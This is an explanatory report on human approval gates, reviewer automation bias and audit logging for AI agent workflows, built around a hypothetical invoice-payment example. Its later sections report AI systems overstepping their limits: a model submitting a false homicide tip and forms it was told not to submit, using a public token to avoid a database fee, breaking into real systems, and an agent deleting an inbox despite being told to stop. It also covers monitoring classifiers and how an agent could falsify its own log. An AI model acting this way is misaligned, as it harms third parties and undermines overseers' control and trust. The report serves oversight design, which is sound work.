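| 2 | Where the code for each step comes from, and which files pass between steps | 2 |
| 3 | The finished code | 0 |
| 4 | The request to run the workflow | 0 |
| 5 | The results | 1 |

Most of the corrections came early, which is consistent with GitLab's argument. At gate 1, the reviewer twice split a step into several. At gate 2, the changes concerned a folder name and the reuse of existing code. A correction at gate 1 takes little work because the agents haven't written any code yet.

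The most serious problem surfaced only at gate 5. The workflow was supposed to simulate a wastewater digester under 20 different conditions, but a fixed value in an existing program made the simulation ignore the differences. The value was already in the code when the run passed gates 3 and 4. An agent that examines finished runs noticed the problem using the results, which nobody had at the earlier gates. It proposed a correction, and the person approved it.

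Six experiments are too few to call gates 3 and 4 useless. A gate that finds something in one run out of five would find nothing in six runs about a quarter of the time. All six workflows eventually gave correct results, while a single coding agent without human feedback succeeded in 9 of 18 attempts. CURATE also differed from that agent in its division of labour and its library of tested code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates. Cutler and colleagues did not report how much time the reviews took, which is needed to apply the cost rule.

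A late gate suits CURATE because a scientist can correct a simulation and run it again. In the invoice workflow, the company could review the outline, data connections and code once before the first real invoice, and again when someone changes the design. The equivalent of gate 4 would have to stop each payment above the limit, because the money will already have been paid by gate 5.

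## How well human reviewers catch errors

The cost rule for the invoice workflow was based on the finance manager stopping 70% of wrong payments. In most experiments on people reviewing AI output, the reviewers caught a smaller share of errors, in one case 14%. If the manager stopped only 40%, a review would be worth its cost for payments above about 1,400 euros instead of 760.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

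Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, even when better information is available. The EU's AI Act mentions it by name. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, explain that it leads to errors of commission, such as approving 42,000 euros because the workflow proposed it, and errors of omission, such as missing a duplicate invoice because the workflow gave no warning.

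*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. A manager with the weak form never opens the invoice, although it is one click away, while a manager with the strong form sees 4,200 on the invoice and still approves 42,000. Showing the invoice on the screen might help the first manager, but not the second.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. This fatigue builds up over many requests, whereas automation bias can affect a reviewer's judgment on the first request of the day.

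### What reviews of the research found

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. One of the largest effects comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what looked like a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

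A hospital would probably not keep a product that is wrong in 12 out of 40 cases, so these percentages don't apply in practice. Rarer errors might be even easier to miss, because reviewers have less reason to expect them.

Some studies in the review found no automation bias. In one study of employment decisions, people followed the advice mainly when it matched their own stereotypes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge subjects they knew little about.

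A trial with pathologists supports the more hopeful view. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting its error. A finance manager who knows the suppliers may therefore catch more errors than a laboratory participant who doesn't know the material, although the radiologists were experts too.

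Adding a person doesn't reliably improve a good system. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis carried out largely by AI agents, found that people and AI together did about a third of a standard deviation worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That average covers many kinds of task and doesn't separate approval gates from other ways of working together.

### Experiments with known errors

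Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

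The researchers traced how far each review got.

| Stage | Reviews that reached it |
|---|---|
| The code contains a hidden defect | 71 |
| The person checks something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| The check concerns a real risk in this task | 40 |
| The check produces evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The person understands the evidence | 30 |
| The person fixes the defect | 26 |

Other kinds of checking caught two more defects. Hardly anyone skipped the review, and the largest share of missed defects came from checks that could not have found the problem. In one task, the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" might not expose that, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would. A manager in the invoice workflow who confirms that every field is filled in is making a similarly general check.

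People who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair. Programming skill helped people catch the defect, but experience with AI agents did not.

Training in AI doesn't stop reviewers from missing errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. If both groups did equally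 well on the three cases without inserted errors, the first group scored about 23 percentage points lower on the other three.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, but they also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, a manager who reviewed 1,000 invoices, ten of them wrong, would stop four or five of the wrong ones and query 99 good ones. The experts caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

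*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied approval gates more directly. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have thought the call useful, so not every failure to block was a lapse in attention.

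The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

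This is the best direct evidence of approval fatigue among these experiments, but the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. People who reach 50 requests may also be those who click fastest anyway. Anthropic published the result to promote a feature that replaces manual approval.

### How often people approve

In daily use, people approve almost all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's engineering article on auto mode put the approval rate at 93%, and in August 2026 the company reported 97%. Many users also let Claude Code run without any approvals. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users do this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 past sessions do it in over 40%.

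Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work instead of approving each step. That may be true, but users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections, or because the agent was slow or doing too much. Few of the listed reasons are closely related to stopping a dangerous action.

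Surveys also suggest that many developers do not review agents' actions closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the figure was almost as high, at 61%. Developers who knew of agent-related security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than the others did, perhaps because they use agents differently. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. The experiments on confidence give reason to treat even that figure with caution.

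A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are wrong. A perfect reviewer and one who refuses 30 requests at random both approve 97%, but the first stops all 30 wrong requests and the second stops about one.

The most useful measurements for telling these two reviewers apart are the share of known wrong requests each one refuses and the share of good requests each one refuses by mistake. Logs can also help, because a reviewer who approves deletions as readily as file reads, or approves a 40-line script within two seconds, probably isn't reading the requests. The company can also count how many approved actions somebody later had to reverse.

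Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything. However, a user may reject a safe plan because they would prefer to do the work differently.

### A hundred hours of review a day

Suppose a company runs 1,000 invoices a day through a workflow with two review gates, and each review takes three minutes. That makes 2,000 reviews, or 100 hours of work, a day. If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on it, the company needs 17 reviewers. At 40 euros an hour, the review time costs 4,000 euros a day.

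With three reviewers instead of 17, each request gets 32 seconds, so reviews can become superficial even if no reviewer chooses to be careless. A backlog at the end of the month would shorten them further.

| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Two gates on every run | 2,000 | 100 |
| One gate on every run | 1,000 | 50 |
| One gate on the largest fifth of payments | 200 | 10 |
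| The same, plus a random 3% of the other payments | 224 | 11.2 |

The last arrangement fits within two people's working day and still provides an estimate of the errors among the smaller payments.

Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of cases from one and 29.6% from the other, presumably because the second was better at identifying its doubtful cases. At 1,000 cases a day, with one three-minute review for each case checked, the difference is almost five hours of work a day.

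In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce.

### Approving actions or supervising outcomes

Some practitioners conclude that approving each action is mostly a formality. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber argues in *The Human in the Loop Illusion* that the 93% approval rate shows the control no longer works as designed. Other evidence strengthens the case, because reviewers also let planted dangers through and have too many actions to review to do better. Approval then mainly produces a record that somebody agreed. On this view, people should set limits, watch results and step in when something goes wrong, while software checks the individual actions.

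In March, Anthropic introduced a mode in which a second model checks the agent's riskier actions (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and in August it made the mode the default on several plans. In a test with paid testers, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that people had approved, while people stopped six that it had allowed. Using both would have caught 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the checker alone.

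Supervision afterwards can't undo an irreversible action. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and intervene.

The test also compared the checker with inattentive people. Anthropic's engineering article reports that an earlier version of the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The article says the mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

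The ritual argument is convincing for file reads, drafts and routine commands, but it fails for payments and deletions. Irreversible actions seem to be rare in general use. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface can't be undone, so a gate on those alone would produce eight approval requests per 1,000 actions. The estimate relies on classifications by Claude, which couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests. In the invoice workflow, however, every run ends in a payment, so the company has to choose which payments a person reviews, based on amount and risk.

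### Remedies that researchers have tested

Fewer requests don't automatically make people more attentive, even though the case for fewer gates follows from the arithmetic. In Yan's experiment, one group first set rules for four categories of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. After statistical adjustment, that was 20 percentage points fewer than the group asked to approve every action. The rule-setting group had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the requests they received to go beyond the task.

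The session contained only a few minutes of decisions, too short for much fatigue to develop, and Yan assigned part of the rules group without randomisation. The result suggests that a company should prohibit some actions outright in advance instead of sending every decision back to a person, but it doesn't refute the case for fewer gates.

Related experiments suggest caution about showing the source beside the extracted value to help reviewers catch misread invoices. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with a model's help, and their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Adding a supporting citation made both correct and wrong advice more persuasive. With a citation, physicians whose own answer was wrong adopted correct advice in 77% of cases instead of 34%, but those who had been right resisted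 wrong advice in only 35% of cases, down from 92%.

Romeo and Conti describe a similar result with heatmaps that marked the areas of a mammogram that led to the AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the suggestion was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest.

An invoice image is better evidence than a citation chosen by a model, since the supplier produced it independently, but the workflow should show the whole page. If it shows only the area around the number the model picked, the manager may confirm that the net amount reads 4,200 and never look at the total below it.

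Approval requests that describe only a command work less well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that requests that didn't reveal an action's effects contributed to 31 of them. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` allows whatever the script contains. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect the exact changes to files were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with people checking better when they have something concrete to look at.

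*Asking people to think first* has some of the better experimental support in Romeo and Conti's review. In one study, participants relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think more, for instance by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. They also liked these interfaces less. But in another study, some people clung to the answer they had first committed to, while others trusted the AI too much once it had agreed with them. For large payments, a clerk could type the amount from the invoice without seeing the extracted value, and a program could compare the two.

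Planted test errors can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, as several of these experiments show. If a manager catches 35 of 50 planted invoices, the true catch rate is probably between 56% and 81%. The test must not be able to cause a payment. Anthropic's vendor changed only the text that testers saw. The invoice workflow could mark test requests so that the payment service rejects them, and hide the mark from the reviewer.

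It is less certain whether planted errors also keep people alert. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the difference may be exaggerated. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects before seeing the results of their first three tasks and 51% afterward, though practice may explain some of the improvement. Telling reviewers which planted errors they missed takes little effort and seems worth trying.

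### Remedies that rest on recommendation

Common recommendations include using two reviewers, requiring them to give reasons for their decisions, and giving them real authority to refuse. The experiments described here did not test any of these as an approval gate, so any case for them has to rely on related evidence.

Two people, like two models, tend to miss the same difficult errors. In the coding experiment, 75% of participants fixed the defect in the easiest task and 8% fixed the one in the hardest. Two independent reviewers with those rates would catch 94% of the easy errors and 15% of the hard ones, or 55% on average if both were equally common. Squaring the average miss rate would ignore the difference in difficulty and predict 66%. Adding a second reviewer also doubles the 100 hours. The second reviewer may check less carefully after seeing the first one's approval, so the workflow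 should hide it until both have answered.

Choosing reviewers with different habits might reduce the overlap. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people's attitudes to AI were a better predictor of how well they handled its suggestions than demographic factors were. But a company would still have to test its own reviewers, because a sceptic may simply reject more invoices that are correct.

Requiring reviewers to give a reason for each decision could make them think, or they could just type "OK". Romeo and Conti cite a study of hiring decisions in which telling people that the AI could be wrong made them check more, but stressing their responsibility did not. A good question would therefore require a fact that the reviewer can only get from the document, such as the last four digits of the supplier's account. At 30 seconds each, giving reasons for 2,000 reviews a day would take almost 17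 hours, so this requirement is best kept for the largest payments.

Reviewers need the authority to act on the errors they notice. Experts in *EduPanel* often recognised the AI's errors without changing their own ratings, and pressure from a manager or a deadline can also stop a reviewer from acting. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface, but this doesn't establish which kind of accountability helps.

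In the invoice workflow, reviewers' authority means that a refusal stops the payment and nobody can release it without a second recorded decision. Their authority also depends on how the company evaluates them. If it judges them by how many requests they approve, each refusal counts against them, even though the software lets them refuse.

Trials of small prompts and reminders may provide better evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for one such trial with physicians. Until there are results from real approval work, a company can test a prompt or reminder by planting the same errors before and after introducing it and counting how many its reviewers catch each time.

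## What an audit log must record

On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. The company had a record of the whole episode, but nobody there noticed the tip until September 28, and the police learned of it in October.

### A false tip in two sets of records

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action the company found. This happened in a test where the model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which described a real killing and had a form for witnesses.

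Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the rules of the test. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but did not forbid submitting forms. Claude wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty.

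| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip, and it lands in the police's tip records, marked as spam |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts reviewing test transcripts, beginning with cybersecurity tests |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds the tip |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police, by the department's account |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) counts 81 days from the tip to the notification. Nobody at either organisation knew about the tip for the first 72 days, and the remaining nine came after the discovery. Anthropic writes that it informed the department on October 8, as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable.

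The order of the review explains much of the wait. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic first read transcripts of cybersecurity tests, then looked for equally severe incidents elsewhere, and only then searched for milder cases. This order is sensible for a company with a huge backlog, but it meant that reviewers reached a false statement to the police only after everything that looked more dangerous.

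Once someone opened the transcript, they could reconstruct the tip's exact wording and see which fields were empty. The police had the text and the time but no sender, and no one could have learned from their records alone that a model wrote the tip.

### Traces and audit logs

A test transcript is a kind of trace, a technical record that developers use to debug a single run. A trace of the invoice workflow might show that the extraction step took two seconds, processed 2,400 tokens and succeeded on the second attempt. Developers can usually edit the settings that produce traces, keep traces for only a sample of runs and delete old traces to save space.

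An audit log serves people who weren't involved in the work it records, such as an accountant or a supplier's lawyer. For a payment, they need to know who approved it, whether that person was allowed to, and whether the bank received the approved amount. They also need some assurance that the people being examined couldn't have altered the log.

The same software can write both traces and audit logs, and audit logs often draw on traces. But a company that relies on traces alone may lack the records an audit needs. The trace of a run may no longer exist by the time someone complains, and a manager's approval may have been given in Slack, outside the trace.

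### The fields

An investigator who wants to reconstruct a run that involved both models and people needs the following.

| Field | Its use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Run and step identifiers | Collect all entries about one invoice, in order |
| Workflow version | Open the graph and settings in use that day |
| Model and prompt version | Find other runs that the same change may have affected |
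| Inputs and outputs, or their hashes | Find the first step with a right input and a wrong output |
| Tool call and arguments | See exactly what the workflow asked the bank to do |
| Identity and permissions used | Establish which person or program acted, and with what authority |
| Proposal shown to the reviewer | Judge whether the reviewer could have noticed the error |
| Decision | Tell an approval from an edit, a refusal or an expired request |
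| Reviewer | Check that the right person answered |
| Time | Put entries from several systems in order, and spot a two-second approval |
| Action carried out | Compare the result with what the reviewer approved |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and even a tiny change gives a different one. An investigator can use a stored hash to confirm that an invoice is the one the workflow read, but cannot recover a lost invoice from the hash, so the company also has to keep the document.

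The tool call and the action need separate entries because they can differ, for example when a bank rejects a payment order. A model can also be wrong about what its own call does. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes another test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission of a form. Several times it submitted the form anyway, expecting another confirmation page. A log that held only the model's account would have been wrong about whether the form had been submitted.

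The field that builders most often forget is probably the proposal shown to the reviewer, since the workflow doesn't need it after the approval. The log has to store the message as the reviewer saw it. If it stores only the underlying data, an investigator can't tell whether the template left out a detail such as the bank account.

### An invoice payment in the log

Suppose an invoice for 4,200 euros arrives from a regular supplier, and the extraction step misreads the amount. In simplified form, the log of this hypothetical run looks like this:

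```text
RUN 8812   workflow v31   trigger: email 5531   3 Nov 2026, UTC

08:14:02  step 1   model A, prompt 12
          in:      email 5531
          out:     contains a bill
08:14:05  step 2   model A, prompt 4
          in:      two attachments
          out:     file F1, hash 9f2c...
08:14:09  step 3   model A, prompt 9
          in:      file F1, hash 9f2c...
          out:     Example Paper Ltd, 42,000.00 EUR
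08:14:10  step 4   program
          in:      Example Paper Ltd
          out:     supplier 310, account ending 7716
08:14:11  step 5   program
          in:      supplier 310, 42,000.00 EUR
          out:     match, order 882, 51,300.00 EUR left
08:14:12  gate     request R77 sent to user 14
          shown:   supplier 310, 42,000.00 EUR, account
                   ending 7716, order 882; no attachment
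10:40:31  gate     request R77 approved by user 14
          limit:   may approve up to 50,000 EUR
10:40:33  step 6   payment service, own credential
          call:    pay(R77)
          sent:    42,000.00 EUR to account ending 7716
          result:  bank accepted, reference B5520
```

Three weeks later, the supplier writes that it has received ten times too much. The investigator searches for bank reference B5520 and works backwards. The payment service sent 42,000 euros, and user 14 had approved 42,000 euros to the same account, so neither the amount nor the account changed between the approval and the payment.

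Step five received 42,000 as its input and accepted it because order 882 covers a year's deliveries and had 51,300 euros left. That was the correct answer for the amount it received. The investigator then opens file F1, confirms that its hash matches, and reads a total of 4,200.00. Step three had the right document but produced the wrong amount, so the error started there. A person should make, or at least confirm, this comparison because automatic fault-finding still picks the wrong step fairly often.

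The log also changes how the manager should be judged. User 14 took almost two and a half hours to answer and approved a payment within the permitted limit. The request had no attachment, and nothing on the screen contradicted the 42,000. The fault lies in the message template, so a reprimand would not correct it.

Finally, the investigator searches for other runs with model A and prompt 9. If someone introduced that prompt on November 1, any invoice processed since then may have been misread in the same way. Without the version fields, the company would have to recheck its whole archive or hope that this was the only case.

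### OpenTelemetry's names for the steps of an AI run

If a workflow, a model provider and a payment service each use their own names for these fields, combining their records takes a lot of translation. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for traces. A trace is made up of spans, each of which records one operation with its start, end and named details.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span for a call to a model. The span's name combines the operation with the requested model, so step three of the invoice workflow might appear as "chat model-a". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for agents. The project's summary, in Ecosyste.ms' *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, also covers metrics, events and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting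 models to tools.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still labels them "Development", and had made no official release there by August 21. It recommends adopting them while keeping track of versions.

That advice matters more for audits than for debugging. Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 added an operation for whole workflows. These changes hardly affect a developer debugging yesterday's run, but an auditor who searches two years of records by the old field name will miss all the entries that use the new one, unless each entry includes the version it follows.

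Wang lists model operations, token usage, agent steps, MCP calls, content events and evaluation results as the shared vocabulary, but doesn't list a reviewer's decision. A company can use the conventions to record the steps that models and tools perform, but it will probably have to define its own fields for the proposal, the decision and the reviewer's authority.

### What the tools keep by default

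n8n stores a good deal about each run. HostAdvice's *Data Retention Policies for n8n Execution Logs (Guide)* describes the input and output of every step, the parameters, and links to any documents or images. But n8n deletes the data of finished runs after 14 days by default, and sooner if the total exceeds 10,000 runs, starting with the oldest.

At 1,000 invoices a day, the second limit takes effect after ten days. By the time the supplier complains about the 42,000 euros, the run data is gone. If Anthropic had run its web test in n8n with these settings, the record of the police tip would have been deleted about eight weeks before anyone looked for it.

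The limit on the number of stored runs can also take effect before the age limit, which surprises users. *Execution History Disappears before EXECUTIONS_DATA_MAX_AGE*, a post by jhambach on n8n's forum, describes an installation with an age limit of 700 hours where, shortly after 1 p.m., the oldest visible run dated from 6:31 that morning. The user had not known about the limit of 10,000 runs and concluded that it was probably the cause. According to n8n's list of settings, a value of zero removes that limit, but the database then grows with every run.

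Another setting determines whether n8n saves successful runs, and a sample configuration in n8n's documentation turns it off. Turning it off saves space, and keeping only the failed runs may be enough for debugging. But n8n counts a run with a silent error as successful, so with the setting off, n8n discards runs that an investigator would need.

n8n treats the design of a workflow differently. n8n's *Workflow history* gives the default for old versions as "keep all versions indefinitely". After a month, a company can therefore still open the graph that paid the supplier, but not the data that passed through it.

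LangGraph, the code-based tool, saves nothing unless the developer attaches storage. Snapshots of a run held in the computer's memory disappear when the program stops, while those in the standard database storage remain by default until somebody deletes them. The snapshots include a prompt version or an approver's name only if the developer's code adds it.

Neither tool's run history is a good place for an audit log. It seems better to copy the fields in the table to separate storage as each step finishes, and let the framework delete its data on its own schedule. How long the company must keep the copy depends on the law, which the next section covers.

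### Making changes visible

If the log is an ordinary database table, anyone with write access can alter it. After the supplier's complaint, somebody could change the amount in request R77 from 42,000 to 4,200. The payment service would then appear to have sent ten times what the manager approved.

Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions. The protection depends on who can turn the restriction off. If the workflow's administrator can, the log is safe from agents and clerks but not from the administrator. Stricter storage services prevent anyone, including the account's owner, from changing or deleting an entry before a date set in advance.

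A hash chain doesn't prevent changes but makes them visible. Each entry gets a hash that a program computes from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash, and H is the hash function. A toy version that can be worked out by hand multiplies the previous hash by ten, adds the payment amount, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. For the first entry, the previous hash is set to zero.

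| Entry | Amount | Toy hash | Toy hash after someone changes entry 1 to 4,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,000 | 96 | 29 |
| 2 | 200 | 93 | 5 |
| 3 | 760 | 41 | 34 |

Nobody edited the second and third entries, but their hashes no longer match. An auditor who knows that the third hash was 41 can tell that someone has altered the log without having kept a copy of it.

The toy function is easy to cheat because changing 42,000 to 41,903 still gives 96. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results and is designed to make such a match infeasible to find.

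Someone who can rewrite an entire hash-chained log can also recompute all the hashes, so the company has to send the latest hash regularly to a place its administrators can't change, such as an outside auditor's system. If it does so every hour, a forger has at most an hour to rewrite the newest entries undetected. Comparing the log with the outside copy also reveals whether its last entries have been deleted, since the shortened chain would otherwise look valid.

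A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. If an agent writes its own log, it can record a payment of 4,200 but pay 42,000, and every hash will still be valid. The payment service should therefore write the payment entry, and a program should compare the log with the bank's statement each day. A payment that appears on the statement but not in the log was made by some route other than the payment service.

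### Credentials that hide who acted

The payment service in the sample log has its own credential. Many workflows use one login for everything, often the login of whoever built them. The bank's records then show the same user whether the accountant paid by hand, the invoice workflow paid, or an agent in an unrelated test paid with a password it found in a file. The PocketOS deletion had this problem, since the agent used a token that the company's founder had created.

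Anthropic's October report describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5, while helping a company researcher with a statistics project, learned that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token. It used one to query the agency's database without paying the fee. Because any visitor can get a token, the agency can't use it to identify who made a query.

Each workflow, or preferably each kind of external action, should have its own credential, and every request should include the run identifier. An entry should also distinguish the program that acted from the person on whose behalf it acted. For example, if user 14 approved a payment and the payment service sent it, the entry should record both roles, not just "User 14".

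### Personal data in the log

An invoice from a sole trader includes a name, a home address and a bank account, and the email that came with it may blame a late delivery on an illness. A log that stores every input in full duplicates this personal data, often where more people can read it than in the original mailbox.

One solution is to keep the documents in a store with restricted access and log only their identifiers and hashes. If the company later has to delete a document, it can do so without breaking the chain, and the log still shows that the document existed and who handled it.

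Hashing alone is weak protection for short values. There are only 100 million possible amounts between one cent and a million euros, and a computer can hash all of them in seconds and look for the match. The program should therefore add a long random value to the data before hashing it, store that value with the document, and delete the two together. After the deletion, hashing every possible amount no longer reveals the original.

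The drawback of this separation is that an investigator can no longer compare the invoice with the output of step three once the invoice is gone. The company has to decide how long being able to make that comparison matters more than the privacy of the people named in its documents, and it should decide this separately for each field.

### A model's explanation and a second run

A log can show that step three turned 4,200 into 42,000, but it may not show why. Many models write out reasoning before an answer, and a log can store that reasoning, but it is also output from the same model. If it reads "the total at the bottom of the page is 42,000", it repeats the error without explaining it.

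Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the problem with four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. An investigator who read "this is only a simulation" in a model's reasoning could take it for an honest misunderstanding. But Anthropic concluded that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real. The belief it stated may have come partly from wanting to finish the task.

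Anthropic was more lenient about the police tip. It judged from the transcript that Claude had only been producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but the company said further analysis might change its view. Reasoning text is worth keeping as a lead, and the log should label it as the model's output.

The log must record the model's original output, because rerunning the step may not reproduce it. Running step three again with the same invoice may return the correct answer, 4,200, but that wouldn't disprove the first error. Models usually choose among likely continuations partly at random, and the provider may have updated or withdrawn the version used in the first run.

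Repeated runs still help estimate how often the step fails. If the model misreads this invoice in three of ten attempts, the page is hard for it to read, and someone should check similar pages. If it never misreads the page again, the investigator should look at what else differed that morning, such as the quality of the image the workflow passed on.

### Reading the log

These fields and hashes help only after someone has a reason to look at the log. The Philadelphia transcript contained the necessary information on July 18, but the review that eventually led to it started five days later. Novaknown, citing other outlets, reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, 19 of them in August. Those came from other runs, but someone who had read the July transcript promptly might have forbidden form submissions in all runs before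 August.

Reading at that scale is hard even with strong models to help. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the models could have had internet access, and found three break-ins. A fourth, from January, turned up in August in a set of transcripts the search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million of them (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as severe.

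The January case had been in the records for about seven months, but the first search missed it because it didn't include the right files. A company needs a complete list of the places where its workflows write logs. Without one, a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

Reading the log afterwards is too late for events that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic also built tooling that blocked all of them in a retest. Because the company already knew those cases when it built the tooling, the retest is weak evidence that it would block an unfamiliar one.

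The invoice company has far less to check. Its thousand runs a day produce perhaps 12,000 log entries, and an ordinary program can check them all overnight. The program could report any payment without an approved request, any amount that differs from the one shown to the reviewer, and any approval by the person who made the request.

None of those rules would have flagged run 8812, because all its later entries agree on 42,000. A clerk has to compare a random sample of payments with the original invoices to find that error before the supplier does. Each warning also needs a named person to receive it and a deadline for telling outsiders. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic ended the test and added a validation step after finding the tip, but the police waited nine days to learn that their files contained a false witness statement.

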